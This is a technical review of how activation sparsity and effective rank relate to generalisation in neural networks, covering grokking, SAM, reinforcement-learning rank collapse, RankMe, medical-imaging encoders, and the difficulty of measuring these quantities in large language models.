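In most training runs, training and test accuracy improve together, so it is hard to tell which of them a change in rank follows. In grokking, they improve at different times, because the network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks rather than photographs.

*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a study of networks trained on data from a physical model of magnetism, found that sparsity changed together with test performance. It reports that many neurons became inactive during grokking, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while many weights approached zero. In a comparison run without grokking, the share of near-zero weights did not change. The plotted measure counts weights smaller than 0.01, so it is only indirect evidence about how many neurons respond to each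 input.

The effective rank of the weight matrices can also fall as test accuracy jumps, as *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) and several earlier studies observed. The 2026 paper follows a transformer with a checkpoint every 250 steps and compares networks that grok with others that fit the training data but never generalise. The second group is an important control because rank might also fall when a network only memorises. The paper measures the rank of weights, though, and the rank of activations can behave differently.

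The last hidden layer can also have a low rank well before a network generalises. Leon summarises 2025 work by Han and colleagues, who found that neural collapse, which produces this low rank, can appear while a network is still memorising. Suppressing the collapse did not prevent later generalisation.

Leon's own experiments include a task in which each input has 40,000 coordinates but only two directions matter. The inputs form four clusters, and opposite clusters share a label. The training set had 200 examples, about 5% of them mislabeled. Leon tested different combinations of brain-inspired mechanisms, including homeostasis, which makes a neuron harder to activate if it fires too often, and gain modulation, which adjusts how strongly it responds. Some networks used all their incoming connections, and others used only the largest 35%.

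| Network | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Activation sparsity | Effective rank, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain modulation only, all connections | Not within 5,000 | 20% | 0.45 |
| All mechanisms except threshold modulation, all connections | 1,694 | 82% | 0.19 |
| All mechanisms, 35% of connections | 1,447 | 86% | 0.46 |
| No gain modulation, 35% of connections | 1,431 | 86% | 0.72 |
| No homeostasis or lateral inhibition, 35% of connections | 3,975 | 26% | 0.20 |

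The four networks that generalised were all sparser than the one that did not, though one was only slightly sparser. Their ranks were less consistent, with some lower than the failed network's and others nearly equal or higher. Sparsity was therefore the better guide to generalisation on this task. However, homeostasis partly imposes sparsity, so a sparse layer in these networks does not necessarily mean that the network found a sparse solution by itself.

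Leon computed sparsity and rank only after training, so the results cannot show whether either changed before test accuracy did. The final values also don't indicate how long a network took to generalise. On the task of multiplying three of 40 inputs, two variants ended with similar activation sparsity (86.8% and 86.9%) and effective rank (0.8% and 1.0% of the maximum), but the first took 66 epochs on average to reach perfect test accuracy and the second took 18.

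## Do sparser or lower-rank features make a network perform better?

Making a network's features sparser or lower in rank does not reliably improve its performance. The experiments on image classifiers left the question open because SAM and large steps change many things at once, and SAM keeps lowering rank after performance has stopped improving. A better test is to change rank directly and keep the rest of training the same. Outside image classification, many researchers assume that higher rank is better. In reinforcement learning, they often treat low rank as a sign of failure, and in self-supervised learning, some pick the network with the highest rank.

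### Forcing a low rank

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the most direct test in their paper on SAM. They took a pretrained vision transformer and BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained the two together on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. The goal was for each photograph and its caption to produce similar output vectors. Each of the two networks ended in a linear layer with a weight matrix W, which the researchers replaced with a product of two matrices,

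W = UV,

where U has h columns and V has h rows. All the information in the output then has to pass through h numbers, so the outputs cannot occupy more than h dimensions. The researchers varied h and kept the rest of the training the same. They measured how often the network chose the wrong match within a batch of 128 image–caption pairs.

| Training | Image retrieval error | Text retrieval error |
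|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| With the bottleneck | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| With SAM | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The bottleneck slightly improved results in one direction and slightly worsened them in the other, while SAM improved both by several points. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM, not the reason it generalises better on natural data.

The test rules out the simplest explanation of SAM's success, that any reduction in the rank of the final layer would help. The result can't be explained by the bottleneck happening to keep the wrong dimensions, because U and V were learned during training and could keep whichever h directions reduced the loss most.

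The bottleneck experiment leaves other explanations open. The bottleneck acts only on the last layer, but SAM lowers the rank in many layers, and in this vision transformer most of the reduction came from the attention blocks. A bottleneck also sets a hard limit on the number of dimensions, while SAM can shrink some directions without removing them. Finally, the experiment changed the rank without SAM, but didn't test SAM with the rank held at its usual level. If the errors still fell to about 19% in that test, it would show that SAM doesn't need the lower rank.

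The conclusion is also limited to natural data, since lower rank and better generalisation did go together in the experiment with three teacher neurons. Low rank can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, since a search for similar images then needs to compare only the leading principal components. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the report on the image generator DALL·E 2, whose developers combined SAM's low-rank features with principal component analysis so that their model had to predict only a third as many tokens.

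### Sparse features can overfit

Sparsity can hurt performance even when the network has learned its features from the data. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compares rich and lazy training in networks with one hidden ReLU layer. A feature here is a neuron's incoming weight vector, and features are sparse when only a few distinct weight vectors remain after training.

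Their argument is easiest to follow on a circle. Let the input be an angle x, and let a neuron pointing at angle θ output max(0, cos(x − θ)). Suppose the network has to learn the function that equals 1 everywhere. Neurons spread continuously over all angles can represent it exactly, because their average output is 1/π at every x. Eight evenly spaced neurons can't, because their sum varies between 2.41 and 2.61, or about 8%, as x moves from the direction of one neuron to the midpoint between two. With 16 neurons the variation is about 2%. A network with few distinct neurons can therefore fit every training point and still be wrong between those points.

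For n training examples, Petrini and colleagues argued that rich training with a very small penalty on the weights leaves at most n distinct neurons, even in an infinitely wide network. Lazy training keeps the continuous spread of random neurons. They then worked out how fast the test error falls with n when the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions. The error is proportional to n^(−β), with

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for lazy training with the neural tangent kernel,

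β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for rich training,

where ν measures the smoothness of the target function. On the circle, where d = 2, the two exponents are equal. In five dimensions with a very smooth target, β is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for rich training, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 in one case and 56 in the other. If the target is rough, with ν below 3.5 in five dimensions, the exponents are equal again.

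The derivation relies on asymptotic arguments and is not a full proof, but simulations in two, three and five dimensions matched the predicted exponents, except for the rich network on the circle with many examples. That network had not trained long enough to reach the predicted error.

Rich training can perform better when the target doesn't depend on some inputs, such as the pixels in the corners of a photograph, because it can make the neurons less sensitive to those inputs. It does worse when the target is constant or smooth along directions that a small set of neurons cannot cover evenly.

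Petrini and colleagues think photographs pose this problem for fully connected networks. Stretching or bending an image slightly doesn't change what it shows, and there are a great many ways to do it. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks had lower test errors with lazy training. To find out whether sensitivity to small deformations could be the reason, the researchers computed

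R = (average squared change in output after a deformation) / (average squared change after random noise of the same size).

The deformations moved each pixel by about one position on average. R was lower for the lazy networks on all three datasets, so deformations affected their outputs less. In a separate run on 32 CIFAR-10 images, the rich network's weight vectors had indeed gathered around a few directions.

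The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Petrini and colleagues did not vary sparsity alone and measure the effect on the error. The explanation also does not apply to convolutional networks, which become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues call this difference unexplained.

In their theory, as in the teacher example with two-dimensional inputs, neither the plain fraction of non-zero activations nor the feature rank would reveal the clustering on the circle. Only a measure that merges similar neurons, such as the feature sparsity coefficient, could detect that few distinct neurons remain. Even then, the network with the lower value could generalise worse.

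Sparsity can also increase as a convolutional network begins to overfit. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that activations in the feature-extraction layers became sparser shortly before the test loss began to rise, across several architectures and types of regularisation. It also reports that, in experiments with a penalty against sparsity, networks with dense activations could learn to tell classes apart without overfitting, even after excessively long training.

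This looks like the opposite of the DenseNet results, where sparser networks had lower test errors. Both results can be right, because the DenseNet errors came from finished networks, while the 2021 study followed the test loss over time. The test loss can rise while the error rate stays the same, because the loss grows when a network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Together, the two results show that an increase in sparsity does not always mean better learning.

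### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A Q-network estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. Nobody supplies the correct values, so the network usually learns from its own earlier estimates. After an action that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the target is

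r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′, Q_old is an earlier copy of the network, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Using one's own estimates as targets in this way is called bootstrapping.

Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that bootstrapping can make the last hidden layer lose most of its dimensions. They trained Q-networks on Atari video games, simulated robots and small grid mazes. In the offline experiments, which used a fixed set of recorded experience, the srank fell in all three settings after an initial learning period. On Atari, it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 neurons. Scores generally got worse as the srank fell, and training on four times as much recorded play did not prevent the collapse.

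The same thing happened when the program trained more intensively on experience it gathered itself. The standard method for Atari updates the network once every four steps of play. Updating more often would ideally let the program learn more from each game, but it made the collapse happen earlier and lowered the scores.

Several further experiments pointed to the targets as the cause:

- In the mazes, the researchers could calculate the correct values of Q. Training directly on those values gave a much higher srank.
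- Restarting the network from new random weights before each round of fitting did not prevent the collapse, so damage passed on through the weights cannot explain it.
- The collapse also occurred when the network only had to evaluate a fixed way of playing.
- It disappeared when the targets were Monte Carlo returns, the total rewards that actually followed each action, which involve no bootstrapping.

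Kumar and colleagues also examined how a low rank might hurt performance. In the mazes, they fit a linear function to predict the correct Q-values from the last hidden layer. The error of the best fit rose as the rank fell, so the layer had lost information the task still required.

To explain the collapse, they modelled each round of fitting as kernel regression. If fitting multiplies the targets by a smoothing matrix A, and P describes which situations and actions follow which, then the estimates after k rounds are

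A(I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)R, with S = γPA,

where R contains the rewards. Consider two directions that S multiplies by 0.9 and 0.1. After one round, the sum in brackets gives both a weight of 1. After many rounds, their weights approach 10 and 1.11, so the first direction dominates and the srank tends to fall. The ratio levels off at nine in this example, so the model accounts for a drift towards low rank better than for a near-total collapse. The general result also assumes a fixed way of playing, a fixed dataset and a condition on S that real problems need not satisfy.

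The researchers then added a penalty on the singular values to counteract the collapse, and scores on offline Atari improved. This is the reverse of the bottleneck test, and changing the rank did change performance. As with SAM, though, the penalty may also have affected training in other ways.

### The link depends on which networks are compared

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used the same srank formula and threshold to test whether the link between rank and scores holds more generally. Among Atari networks that differed only in learning rate, all trained with one algorithm and small batches of 32 examples, those with a higher srank tended to score better at the end of training. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

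The likely reason is that many settings affect rank without affecting the score. The broader experiments tested 128 variations in activation function, dataset size, extra training losses and other choices, each trained for 20 million steps. Switching the activation function, using SAM or adding a loss that compares altered versions of the same image could raise the srank without necessarily improving the score. The direction of such effects can also vary. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that combining SAM with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, can lower the rank.

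Gulcehre and colleagues also found that a low srank can mean different things at different times. They describe three phases of training:

1. The network learns simple behaviours that ignore much of its surroundings, and the srank drops to a very low value.
2. It learns more complex behaviours and earns high rewards.
3. In some runs, it loses the capacity to represent what it needs, and both the srank and the score fall.

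A network with a low srank early in training may therefore be about to improve, while a drop in srank late in training can be a warning sign. Telling the two apart requires tracking srank throughout training and comparing runs with otherwise similar settings.

The study also disputes part of the earlier explanation, finding that bootstrapping alone was not enough to account for the collapse. In 2021, Lyle and colleagues proposed another possible cause, training repeatedly on the same data. Higher rank was not always an advantage. Networks that learned to imitate recorded actions had a higher srank than offline Q-networks, but the Q-networks were more robust to random disturbances introduced only during testing.

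The two studies partly agree. Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong link between rank and performance in Q-networks with ReLUs that trained for many steps on a fixed dataset, which is close to the setting where Kumar and colleagues had seen it. The link did not extend to other networks and settings. Someone who follows one kind of Q-network through training can reasonably treat a late fall in srank as a warning, but comparing the sranks of differently built networks is a poor way to predict which will score higher.

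### RankMe: choosing networks by high rank

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels and leaves the choice of task for later. One common approach trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. The network could do this by giving every image the same output, so training methods include a way to keep the outputs for different images apart. When that only partly succeeds, the outputs occupy few dimensions, a problem known as dimensional collapse.

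*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the effective rank of these outputs to choose between training runs. The usual way to choose is to train a classifier on labelled images, which defeats part of the purpose of learning without labels. RankMe needs only the outputs for about 25,600 images, with no labels or further training.

In these networks, an encoder produces the representation that people use for later tasks, and a small extra network called the projector turns it into the embeddings that the training loss acts on. RankMe measures the rank of the embeddings, but the performance that matters is usually the encoder's, so Garrido and colleagues checked whether the two go together. They found that when the embeddings performed better, the encoder's representations almost always did too. The rank on the training images also closely tracked the rank on other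 datasets, with correlations above 0.99.

The argument for high rank comes from linear classifiers. Suppose the embeddings form a matrix Z and a linear classifier computes ZW + b. Its outputs can have a rank at most one higher than that of Z. If the correct answers form a matrix Y with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, a set of predictions of rank R has a squared error of at least

s²_(R+1) + s²_(R+2) + …

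With 1,000 equally common classes, all the singular values of Y are equal, so predictions of rank 200 leave at least 80% of the sum of squares unexplained. This lower bound falls to zero once the rank reaches the number of classes.

This bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. If each of the 1,000 classes occupied its own point on a circle, a linear classifier could identify every class correctly from just two dimensions by giving the highest score to the class with the nearest point. The classes would be very close together, so low rank may still make classification harder in practice, but the argument for RankMe relies on experiments to show this.

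Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods, all using the same ResNet-50 encoder, and evaluated them on 11 datasets. Within each method, networks with a higher rank generally classified better, most clearly for DINO. The pattern also held when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour rule.

They then chose the training settings that gave the highest rank. The table compares the accuracy achieved with these settings to the accuracy achieved with settings chosen using ImageNet labels. The classifiers use the embeddings. VICReg and SimCLR are two other self-supervised methods.

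| Setting to choose | ImageNet: by labels | ImageNet: by rank | Other datasets: by labels | Other datasets: by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 59.7% | 59.6% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 52.6% |

Across the nine settings tested, choosing by rank gave ImageNet results that were on average 0.3 points lower than choosing by labels. For SimCLR's temperature, choosing by rank gave better results on the other datasets, perhaps because the best setting for ImageNet was too specific to it. The worst case was DINO's teacher temperature, where choosing by rank gave results three points lower on the other datasets.

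According to the paper, RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method, because rank isn't the only thing that affects performance. A high rank is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it. On a dataset of car models, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank. Some full-rank networks were degenerate and performed badly. When the researchers trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, they excluded ranks above what the encoder could realistically produce.

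Garrido and colleagues also varied settings that directly affect the rank, such as the weight of the loss term that keeps the outputs spread out. This makes their experiments resemble the narrow comparison by Gulcehre and colleagues, in which higher rank was also associated with better scores.

### Medical scans do not follow the rule

Two studies from 2026 measured effective rank in networks trained on unlabelled medical scans, and neither found that it predicted performance. Vaish and colleagues compared encoders for three-dimensional scans. They kept each encoder fixed, trained another network on top of it to outline organs and tumours, and measured the overlap with the correct outlines as a Dice score from 0 to 100.

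Seven of the encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same brain scans, but with different methods. The table shows their results on nine MRI datasets. Each rank is the average of the researchers' values for brain and body scans, as a share of the maximum for ten scans.

| Training method | Effective rank, share of maximum | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.32 | 72.0 |
| SimMIM | 0.36 | 69.8 |
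| Volume Fusion | 0.29 | 69.2 |
| Models Genesis | 0.42 | 69.0 |
| SimCLR | 0.57 | 68.0 |
| Swin UNETR | 0.48 | 66.2 |
| VoCo | 0.59 | 65.7 |
| None (random weights) | 0.44 | 63.9 |

Among the seven trained encoders, the correlation between rank and Dice score is about −0.8, so encoders with a higher rank tended to do worse. The untrained encoder had a higher rank than four of the trained ones. In the larger comparison on 15 datasets, the encoder 3DINO had by far the highest rank, 0.83 of the maximum, but a Dice score of only 60.6. nnFoundation had a rank of 0.37 and a Dice score of 66.5.

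These results don't refute RankMe's own claims, because they compare different methods. SimCLR and VoCo learn partly by contrasting the scans in a batch, which tends to spread their outputs apart, while MAE and SimMIM learn to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan. The rank may therefore reflect the training method more than the quality of the result. Vaish and colleagues also computed the rank from one vector per scan, but outlining an organ depends on the vectors for individual patches.

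That second difference cannot be the whole explanation. On tasks that use one vector per scan, 3DINO scored lowest of eight encoders at detecting COVID-19 and made the largest errors in estimating age from a brain scan, but it came second at finding scans with the same lung-cancer status.

*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to RankMe's conditions. It used JEPA, a method that trains a network to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a scan, with and without an added penalty. The penalty discourages dimensions that barely vary or duplicate one another, so it should raise the effective rank. The network trained with the penalty did have the highest rank of the four tested through most of its layers.

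The researchers then kept the encoders fixed and trained a classifier on top of them to recognise various conditions. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | JEPA | JEPA with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI data | 0.680 | 0.709 |
| Alzheimer's disease, NACC data | 0.672 | 0.719 |
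| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI data | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, NACC data | 0.612 | 0.569 |
| Tumour grade, two groups | 0.590 | 0.673 |
| Tumour grade, several groups | 0.599 | 0.640 |
| Autism | 0.531 | 0.572 |

The penalty improved performance on five of the seven tasks, which partly supports RankMe. It reduced performance on both datasets for mild cognitive impairment, which affects the brain more subtly than Alzheimer's disease. Several of the differences are small. On the ADNI data, the AUC varied more between test groups than it changed with the penalty, and the other results come from a single split of the data.

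Ergün and colleagues compared training methods and concluded that the order of the ranks did not match the order of the AUCs. An encoder trained with MAE had a lower rank than the penalised JEPA network through most of its layers, but reached an AUC of 0.914 for Alzheimer's disease on the ADNI data, against 0.709 for the JEPA network.

### When losing dimensions helps and when it hurts

Whether low rank helps depends on which directions a network discards and what it has to do afterwards. A linear classifier or regression that reads the hidden layer has to learn one weight for each direction, and random variation in the training labels makes every weight slightly wrong. For least-squares regression on k independent, normally distributed features, with n examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected extra test error is

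σ²k/(n − k − 1).

With 100 examples, fitting 50 features adds 1.02σ² of error, while fitting five adds only 0.05σ². If the answer depends on just those five, discarding the other 45 removes nearly all of this error. The benefit shrinks as data accumulates, since with 10,000 examples keeping all 50 features adds only 0.005σ². But if one of the discarded features accounts for a share b² of the variation in the answer, that share is lost however much data is available.

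A classifier used for only one task can therefore discard a lot of information about its inputs without becoming less accurate. With complete neural collapse, a ten-class network gives all photographs of dogs the same activations in its last hidden layer. This does no harm if the task is to separate dogs from cats and trucks, but nobody could train a classifier on that layer to distinguish breeds of dog.

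Discarding directions is riskier for self-supervised networks because their later tasks are not known in advance. A similar problem arises for Q-networks within a single run. Their targets keep changing as they learn, so directions that seem useless for the current targets may be needed for later ones. This fits the maze experiments, in which the correct values became harder to predict from the hidden layer as its rank fell.

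The sparse networks that Petrini and colleagues studied fail for a different reason. They have too few distinct neurons to represent a smooth function evenly in all directions, even if they have not lost any directions. Counting dimensions would not reveal this shortage, and adding dimensions would not necessarily fix it.

Ergün and colleagues also took their encoders, which had learned general features, and trained them further to recognise Alzheimer's disease. In three of the four encoders, the variance became concentrated in far fewer directions in the middle or later layers. The AUC on the ADNI data rose from 0.680 to 0.759 for JEPA without the penalty, and from 0.922 to 0.945 for a version of MAE with an extra loss for fine detail. For ordinary MAE, whose rank had also dropped, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.866.

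## What limits these measures in large language models?

Most current large language models have hardly any activations of exactly zero, a few huge activations can dominate the variance, and a layer may represent far more features than it has dimensions. Rank also falls, rises and falls again during training, so a low value can accompany either new abilities or lost ones. Computation is a smaller problem. Computing the rank of a hidden layer is feasible even in a large model, but merging correlated neurons takes more compute, and the Jacobian rank is usually infeasible to compute.

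### What the calculations cost

The Jacobian has one row per input and one column per parameter. For the DenseNet that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it would have about 5 × 10⁴ rows and 2 × 10⁷ columns. In the standard 32-bit format, which uses four bytes per entry, it would take up about 4 terabytes. Using as many inputs as parameters, as they did for their small networks, would increase that to 1,600 terabytes. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the Jacobian would take up 320 terabytes for just 10,000 tokens, even with a single output per token instead of one for every entry in the model's vocabulary.

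A program can avoid storing J by computing JJᵀ, which has only one row and one column per input and whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J. For 50,000 inputs, JJᵀ takes up 10 gigabytes. The gradients still don't fit in memory together, so the program has to compute many of them repeatedly. Squaring also loses precision. A singular value 10,000 times smaller than the largest becomes an eigenvalue 100 million times smaller, which is indistinguishable from rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Nam and colleagues proposed a measure of richness that takes less computation and uses only the last hidden layer.

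The feature sparsity coefficient requires the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. For 50,000 neurons, the correlation matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes. Layers in language models are approaching this size. Qwen2.5-32B, which Szatkowski and colleagues tested, has 64 layers with 27,648 neurons each, so its matrices would take up about 3 gigabytes per layer and 196 gigabytes in total. Computing them one layer at a time is feasible, but doing so at hundreds of checkpoints is awkward.

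Computing rank takes much less computation for the vectors passed between blocks of a language model, because these have fewer dimensions. With 8,192 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 67 million entries and takes up 268 megabytes, and finding its eigenvalues is routine. Doubling the width quadruples the memory and multiplies the work of finding the eigenvalues by eight.

### Streaming and sampling

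A program can compute the covariance matrix without storing the activations. It reads the tokens in batches and keeps three running totals: the number of tokens N, the sum of the activation vectors h, and the sum of the products hhᵀ. At the end,

C = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ − h̄h̄ᵀ,

where h̄ is the average vector. The savings are large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used 10 million vectors for each type of activation they studied. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each vector has 4,096 dimensions, storing them would take 164 gigabytes, while the sum of the products takes 67 megabytes.

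Streaming gives the same answer as storing everything, apart from rounding, but subtracting the squared mean from the mean square can make rounding errors serious. Suppose one dimension has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean square is 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so this rounds to 1,000,000 and the computed variance is 0 instead of 0.01. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, kept their totals in 64-bit numbers, which avoids the problem.

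In language models, the effective rank of the covariance matrix can be much lower than that of the activation matrix. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix follow a power law, with eigenvalue k proportional to k^(−α). For α = 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 431 (11% of the width) for the covariance matrix and about 3,138 (77%) for the activation matrix. Li and colleagues and Roger and colleagues used the covariance matrix, while Wang and colleagues and Szatkowski and colleagues used the activation matrix, so values from the first two papers can't be compared directly with values from the other two.

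The choice of tokens also causes errors, because tokens from the same text share its topic, language and style and so are not independent samples. Suppose one part of the activation depends only on the text as a whole and varies equally in 1,000 dimensions. A sample of 100 texts with 1,000 tokens each contains 100,000 vectors but only 100 independent values of this part. The approximate formula for finite samples then gives it a participation ratio of about 91 instead of 1,000. More tokens from the same texts would not raise this estimate, but using 10,000 texts would raise it to about 909.

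Li and colleagues avoid this dependence by using only the last token of each text. Their main measurements use 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens, and they say the method needs about 10,000 samples. The drawback is that the result describes only one position in each text.

Szatkowski and colleagues computed the effective rank separately for each batch of tokens, averaged the results and divided by the width. Larger models had lower values, which they took as a sign of greater redundancy. However, the effective rank of a batch cannot exceed its number of tokens. If the batches contained fewer tokens than the layers had dimensions, dividing this limit by a larger width could produce the same trend without any difference in redundancy. Averaging over more batches would not raise the limit.

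### Smooth activation functions leave few exact zeros

Most current language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, instead of ReLU. For large positive inputs they behave almost like ReLU, but moderately negative inputs give small negative outputs instead of zero. For example,

SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)),

so SiLU(−1) is −0.27. The feedforward layers, where most of these functions are, usually also multiply two versions of their input x:

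intermediate activations = (Wᵤx) ⊙ SiLU(W_g x),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This design is called SwiGLU, and the factor SiLU(W_g x) is the gate. A small value in either factor makes a neuron's output small, but an exact zero is rare.

Researchers have to choose a threshold below which an activation counts as zero, and that choice can determine the result. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a ReLU outputs exactly zero half the time. For SiLU, 1.6% of outputs are smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, 16% are smaller than 0.1, and 69% are smaller than 0.3. With a fixed threshold, the measured sparsity also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying Wᵤ by ten and dividing the next weight matrix by ten makes every intermediate activation ten times larger without changing the model's function.

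Szatkowski and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a rule based on each vector's magnitude. They keep the entries with the largest absolute values until these make up a share p of the total, and set the rest to zero. For the vector (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose entries sum to 10, p = 0.8 keeps the first two entries and gives an activation sparsity of 67%. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps three entries and the sparsity is 50%.

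They ran each model on nine standard tests with different values of p to avoid picking p arbitrarily. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table shows some of their results for the feedforward layers of three model families. Instruction tuning is further training to follow users' requests.

| Model | Intermediate | Gate | Layer input | Intermediate, after instruction tuning |
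|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 39.6% | 39.4% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% | 68.8% |

Larger models generally have higher critical sparsity, meaning they can do without more of their activations, though the pretrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters has a higher value than the one with 32 billion. Instruction tuning raised the critical sparsity of Gemma3-27B by ten percentage points and lowered that of Qwen2.5-3B by eleven. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tests, so it depends on the task as well as the model.

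Critical sparsity was designed for making models faster, and it is a poor measure of feature learning. It has no useful value at initialisation, because an untrained model would answer at random even with nearly all its activations removed. Effective rank does not reliably predict critical sparsity either. Relative to their width, the gates had about the same effective rank as the intermediate activations, but far fewer gate values could be removed without much loss of performance.

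### Sparsity depends on the choice of axes

Counting zeros makes sense only if the individual coordinates mean something. In a feedforward layer they do, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream, the running sum to which each block of a transformer adds its output, has no such preferred coordinates. The blocks read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices leaves the model's function unchanged. If a block computes Wh from the residual vector h, and Q is a rotation, then

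(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh.

The vector (1, 0) has one zero, but after a 45° rotation it becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has none. The normalisation step in models such as Llama and Qwen also allows such rotations, once its scale factors are merged into the next weight matrix. Training may still favour some axes over others, because the Adam optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

The sparsity of a residual stream therefore partly depends on which axes the model uses. The input to a feedforward layer is the residual stream after normalisation, with no activation function in between. In the table above, the critical sparsity of this input in Gemma3-27B was 50.8%, almost the same as the 53.0% for the gates. A model can evidently do without many coordinates even when no activation function has been applied to them, so a high critical sparsity is weak evidence that each remaining coordinate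 represents a feature. Rank does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotations preserve it.

### A few huge activations can dominate the variance

Effective rank has a different weakness, because a few enormous activations can lower it sharply. The first token of a text often receives a large share of the attention regardless of what it is (an effect called an attention sink), and its activations can be enormous. For example, if a layer has 1,000 dimensions, each with variance 1, and the first of every 512 tokens also has an activation of 2,000 along one direction, that direction's variance rises to about 7,800, which is 89% of the total. The effective rank of the covariance matrix then falls from 1,000 to about 3. The effective rank of the activation matrix falls only to about 756, because it gives less weight to large values.

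Roger and colleagues left out the first position of every sequence for this reason. Wang and colleagues excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average. Both choices make the rank more representative of ordinary tokens, but two studies of the same model can get different ranks if they treat a fraction of a percent of the tokens differently.

Huge activations also distort measurements of sparsity. In some layers of Gemma3-27B, Szatkowski and colleagues found zeros even at p = 1, when the rule should keep every entry. They attribute this to rounding. For example, 32-bit numbers near 100,000 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a running total that large leaves it unchanged. The running total then reaches the full sum before the rule has counted the smallest entries.

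A high-variance direction isn't necessarily important to the model. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, by removing directions from the last layer's representation.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 directions | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
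| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed accuracy, while keeping only those ten reduced it to chance or below. The information needed for the task was in the many weaker directions. A measure that gives most weight to large eigenvalues can therefore change a lot when little of importance has changed, and one that ignores small eigenvalues may miss this information.

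### A layer can hold more features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features, meaning directions in activation space, than they have dimensions. If a layer stores several features in the same dimensions, even a perfect measurement of rank would not give the number of features.

A small example shows how this can work. Take three vectors of length 1 in the plane, v₁, v₂ and v₃, at angles of 120° to one another. The layer outputs v₁ if the first feature is present, v₂ for the second and v₃ for the third, and the next layer reads feature j from the output h by computing

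max(0, vⱼ·h).

If only the first feature is present, the three products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is present at a time. If the first two are present together, their readings drop to ½ each, and the third stays at 0.

A real layer has far more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 40 features of strength 1 are present, their combined interference with the reading of another feature is about √40/64, or 0.1. Interference limits how many features can be present at once, but the layer can represent many more than 4,096 in total. The rank of its activations cannot exceed 4,096, and it need not change if training adds 10,000 features along directions that combine the existing dimensions.

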